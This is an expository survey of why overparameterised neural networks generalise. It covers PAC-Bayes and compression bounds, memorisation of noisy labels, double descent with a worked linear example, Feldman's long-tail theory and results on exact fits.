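Regularisation improves predictions, but networks predict well without it. The older theory therefore still fails to explain their accuracy, even if regularisation shrinks the class of functions that training can reach. With random cropping and weight decay, the small Inception reached a test accuracy of 89.05%, compared with 85.75% without either. On ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1%, Inception V3 reached 59.80% without any regularisation and 72.95% with data augmentation alone.

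### Bounds for the function that training finds

These results don't rule out bounds that depend on the trained network instead of on everything its architecture can represent. One such bound uses the total weight of a network with one hidden layer. For inputs of length 1, a single unit's correlation with N random labels is at most about 2√N. The set of networks with total weight at most W therefore has a Rademacher complexity of at most about 2W/√N, however many units the networks have. For 50,000 samples and a total weight of 10, the bound is only about 0.09.

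PAC-Bayes bounds use a prior over functions, chosen before seeing the data. The simplest relative of these bounds assigns each function h a number P(h), such that the numbers for all functions add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2N ).

The proof starts with one fixed function h, for which the probability that the test error exceeds the training error by more than t is at most e^(−2Nt²). Setting this expression equal to δ·P(h) and solving for t gives the bound for h. Since the values of P(h) sum to at most 1, the probability that the bound fails for any function is at most δ.

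Adding functions to the class does not weaken this bound for a function that already has a high P(h). If a trained network can be compressed to C bits, its P(h) can be set to about 2^(−C). With 50,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the bound for a network compressed to 1,000 bits is its training error plus about 8 percentage points. A function that fits random labels on CIFAR-10 almost always takes at least 166,000 bits, which adds at least 107 points. Since error cannot exceed 100%, the bound then gives no guarantee, and none is possible for random labels.

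Wilson (2025) uses such bounds to argue in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images.

Wilson also shows that models other than deep networks behave this way. A polynomial of degree 150, trained with a penalty that rises steeply with the power of x, fits simple data mostly with its low powers but can use the high ones to fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, an older statistical model that can correspond to an infinitely wide network, fits CIFAR-10 exactly even when some labels are random. Its predictions on new images get gradually worse as the share of random labels grows, as they do for neural networks.

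Both sides agree that Rademacher complexity and VC dimension don't explain why networks that can fit everything still predict well. Zhang's team asked for a precise sense in which huge networks are simple. The compression bound provides one, but it applies only after training has found a compressible function. Wilson reports evidence that larger networks are more compressible after training, and calls the reason an open question.

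### Regular patterns before noise

A network that can store random labels may still treat real data differently. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues compared the two cases during training in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), using fully connected networks with two layers of 4,096 ReLUs on MNIST and a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10.

In one test, researchers trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 samples. With real data, it classified many samples correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time. When random noise replaced the images, error rates differed between samples no more than chance would produce. Some real samples are easier than others, as expected if the network learns patterns that many samples share.

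They then replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fit most of the training set, then fell as it fit the random labels. To measure how complicated the learned function was, they searched for changes to each held-out image, of at most 0.3 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255, that altered the predicted class. The share of images for which they found such a change rose sharply as the network went from learning real patterns to fitting the random labels.

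Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout could greatly reduce a network's accuracy on random training labels without reducing its accuracy on new images when it was trained on real ones. They took this as a sign that good predictions do not depend on memorisation. Feldman and Zhang object in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) that even the regularised networks memorised a significant fraction of the random labels and fit the true labels almost perfectly. The experiment therefore supports the claim about the order in which networks learn, but does not show that they could predict as well without memorising.

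Later studies confirm this order. *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also found that networks can memorize without losing their ability to learn, and that dropout reduces memorization. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), small networks fit mostly the correctly labeled images and almost none of the mislabeled ones. Large networks fit the mislabeled images too, and confidently gave the same wrong answers for inputs close to them.

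It is less clear where in a network the memorising happens. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) infers from several studies that it happens in the last layer or last few layers. Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer, keeping the earlier ones fixed, and completely failed to detect memorised samples, so they conclude that most of the memorising happens before the last layer. Both can be right if most of it happens in the few layers just before the last one.

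### Why the test error peaks when a model can just fit its data

As a model gains parameters, its test error usually falls at first. It often then peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model can just fit its training set, and falls again. The second fall suggests that extra parameters do more than add room for noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites work on the peak from as early as 1989.

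A linear model with two samples shows the cause. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ and the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), so both labels should be 1. Noise changes the second label to 1.1. With two coefficients there is only one exact fit, and the noise moves it from (1, 0) to (0, 1). An error of 0.1 in one label changes both coefficients by 1 because the inputs are so similar that the coefficients must change a lot to make the outputs differ by 0.1.

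Adding a third feature, equal to 1 for the first sample and −1 for the second, allows infinitely many exact fits. The usual choice is the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which gradient descent finds if it starts from zero. With this fit, the same noise changes no coefficient by more than 0.05, because the two samples differ clearly in the new feature.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculated the expected error exactly. The label is a weighted sum of many independent, normally distributed features plus noise, and the model uses only p of the features. Let b be the sum of the squared true coefficients of the features in the model, and let s be the same sum for the omitted features plus the variance of the noise. Omitted features act as extra noise, because the model cannot predict their effect. The expected squared error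 on new data is

s · (1 + p/(N − p − 1)) if p ≤ N − 2,

b · (1 − N/p) + s · (1 + N/(p − N − 1)) if p ≥ N + 2,

and infinite in between. The term with b appears because the shortest exact fit recovers, on average, only a share N/p of the squared length of the true coefficients. For 40 samples, 100 features chosen in random order, squared coefficients that add up to 1 and a noise variance of 0.04, the formula gives:

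| Features in the model (p) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
| 39 to 41 | Infinite |
| 42 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

The model with all 100 features fits the noise exactly and still has the lowest error. In this example there is no initial descent, because with so few samples the first features add more error than they remove. The result also depends on not knowing which features matter. If the most useful features come first and importance falls off quickly, the lowest error occurs at some p below N. In other work on linear models, the right amount of regularisation removed the peak.

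Networks with fixed random hidden units behave similarly. With 10,000 MNIST digits, the test error peaked at 10,000 random features, where the classifier was no better than guessing. As more features were added, the error fell below the lowest error of any smaller model. In a simpler test with ten data points, going from 40 to 4,000 random ReLUs reduced the norm of the coefficient vector, adjusted for the number of units, from about 695 to 159.

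When Belkin's group trained all the weights of a network on 4,000 digits in ten classes, the threshold was again at about one parameter for each output on each sample, or 40,000 parameters. For language models, Morris and colleagues place the threshold where the information in the training data equals the model's capacity in bits.

### Label noise in deep networks

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the peak in modern architectures. They trained residual networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with wrong labels on up to 20% of the training images. Without wrong labels, the test error only levelled off near the threshold. As the share of wrong labels grew, a clear peak appeared and moved towards larger networks, as the threshold should if wrong labels are harder to fit. On CIFAR-100, the test error peaked even with the original labels.

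The number of parameters alone does not determine where the peak occurs. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of samples it can fit with almost no training error. They expect unusual behaviour when this number is close to N. This predicts two further effects, and they observed both:

- **Training time:** Longer training lets a network fit more samples. For large networks trained on partly wrong labels, the test error fell, rose as the network began to fit everything, and fell again with more training.
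- **More data:** Additional samples can move a model from well above the threshold to just at it. Some transformers trained to translate German into English did worse with 18,000 sentences than with 4,000.

Stopping training early usually removed the peak, because the network then never reached zero training error.

Their explanation extends the linear one. At the threshold, effectively only one function fits the data, and making it fit a few wrong labels spoils its predictions elsewhere. A larger network can fit the data exactly in many ways, and training finds one that fits the wrong labels with less damage. Averaging the predictions of several networks helped most near the threshold, as expected if each network is very sensitive to noise. They offer this explanation as an intuition and have not proved it for deep networks.

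*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) explains why the peak is sometimes missing. It splits the test error into bias, the error of the average prediction over many training sets, and variance, the spread around that average. As networks get wider, bias falls steadily while variance rises and then falls. The total peaks only if the rise in variance outweighs the fall in bias, and wrong labels increase the variance. Consistent with this, networks trained to tell threes from fives in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) improved steadily with width, but their test error had a clear peak when 20% of the training labels were wrong.

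### When storing rare examples lowers the error

Double descent explains how fitting noise can be harmless, but it doesn't give a reason to fit it. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that fitting noise can be worthwhile because useful and useless samples can be impossible to tell apart.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many types. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, seen from different angles and against different backgrounds. A few types are common and many are rare. Suppose a training set contains only one picture of some type, and its label can't be inferred from the other pictures. If the type makes up about 1/N of all pictures, storing the label improves predictions on future pictures of that type. If the type is much rarer, storing the label barely helps. A model can't tell these cases apart from one picture, so the best strategy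 is to store the label either way.

The cost of failing to fit such a sample is the average frequency of a type that appears exactly once. If α is the frequency of a type, this average is

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(N−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(N−1)].

Feldman calculates how much test error rises when a model doesn't fit some of its training samples, for 50,000 samples and 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i). Each sample the model doesn't fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to the test error. About 17% of the samples are the only ones of their type, and fitting none of them adds about 7 percentage points to an unavoidable error of about 15% with ten classes.

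The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If a type appears only once, its label is the best available guess, even if it turns out to be wrong. For a common type, the other samples show that the label is wrong, and storing it can make predictions worse.

To test the theory, Feldman and Zhang measured how much a network memorises a sample's label. They took the probability that the network classifies the sample correctly after training with it, and subtracted the probability that it does so after training without it. Retraining for every sample would take millions of runs, so they trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and, for each image, compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

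For about 32% of the training images, the difference was at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for an equally large random selection. The gap is modest, but if memorised images were mostly useless, one would expect removing them to lower accuracy less than removing random images.

Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 cases in which memorising one training image raised the accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. These cases covered 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, and 1,298 of those test images depended strongly on only one training image. The two images in most pairs clearly looked alike. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, where the images vary less and each class has many examples.

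Results from training methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of any single sample also fit this account. Feldman cites a study in which such training reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for ordinary training. These methods also add noise, so the lower accuracy may have more than one cause. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the theorems apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorisation can be more useful than Feldman's model suggests, because memorised rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of features.

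### Which exact fits predict well

Many different functions fit the same training data, and some of them predict badly. Yu and colleagues proved this for networks with about √N parameters, where N is the number of training samples. They also give conditions under which an exact fit must predict well. They consider data in which inputs with different labels are at least some fixed distance apart. For each such source of data, some fixed number K of parameters is enough to fit almost any training set drawn from it, however large. Every exact fit with at most K parameters predicts well once N is at least of order K²·ln K. If K is 1,000, this takes millions of samples.

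No fast algorithm can always find such small networks unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Yu and colleagues also describe a fast method that predicts well if there are enough samples, but its networks have on the order of N²d parameters. For some sources of data, the number of samples that any exact fit needs to predict well grows exponentially with the input dimension d.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, instead study how well a typical exact fit predicts. Their deliberately crude training rule chooses the weights uniformly at random from all settings that fit the data. They prove that even a network chosen this way predicts well if a much smaller network could explain the data.

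Let the large network have width W and depth D, and the small one width w. The proof compares two volumes in the space of weights.

1. A function that is wrong on more than a share t of new inputs fits N random samples with probability at most e^(−tN). On average, settings that fit the data but predict badly therefore fill at most this share of the space.
2. We can place the small network inside the large one and choose biases that keep all the other units switched off. The weights leading out of those units then have no effect and can take any value. Only about wWD weights have to stay within a narrow range. If each range is a fraction 1/q of the allowed values, these good settings fill a share of about q^(−wWD).
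3. The good settings outweigh the bad ones once t is larger than about wWD·ln q / N.

With W = 1,000, D = 10 and w = 10, the large network has about ten million weights, but only about 100,000 of them must stay within a narrow range. The number of samples needed grows with the smaller number times ln q, which can grow with the small network's depth.

No one can use this rule in practice, but Madhow and Wang chose it to show what the architecture contributes without help from the optimiser. Wilson cites supporting experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the data well. The resulting networks could compete with ones trained by SGD.

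Madhow and Wang also allow some training labels to be wrong. If a fraction ε of them is wrong, the bound on the error is of order Wε, up to logarithmic factors and the depth of the small network. For W = 1,000 and 1% wrong labels, Wε is 10, or 1,000%, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a network of this width.

The review *Deep learning* (2021) calls overfitting benign when a model fits noisy data closely and still predicts very well. According to *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023), researchers understand about 95% of double descent, but outside simple linear models they can't yet say in general when fitting noise is benign and when it is harmful. In practice, the effect is often between the two, but much closer to benign.
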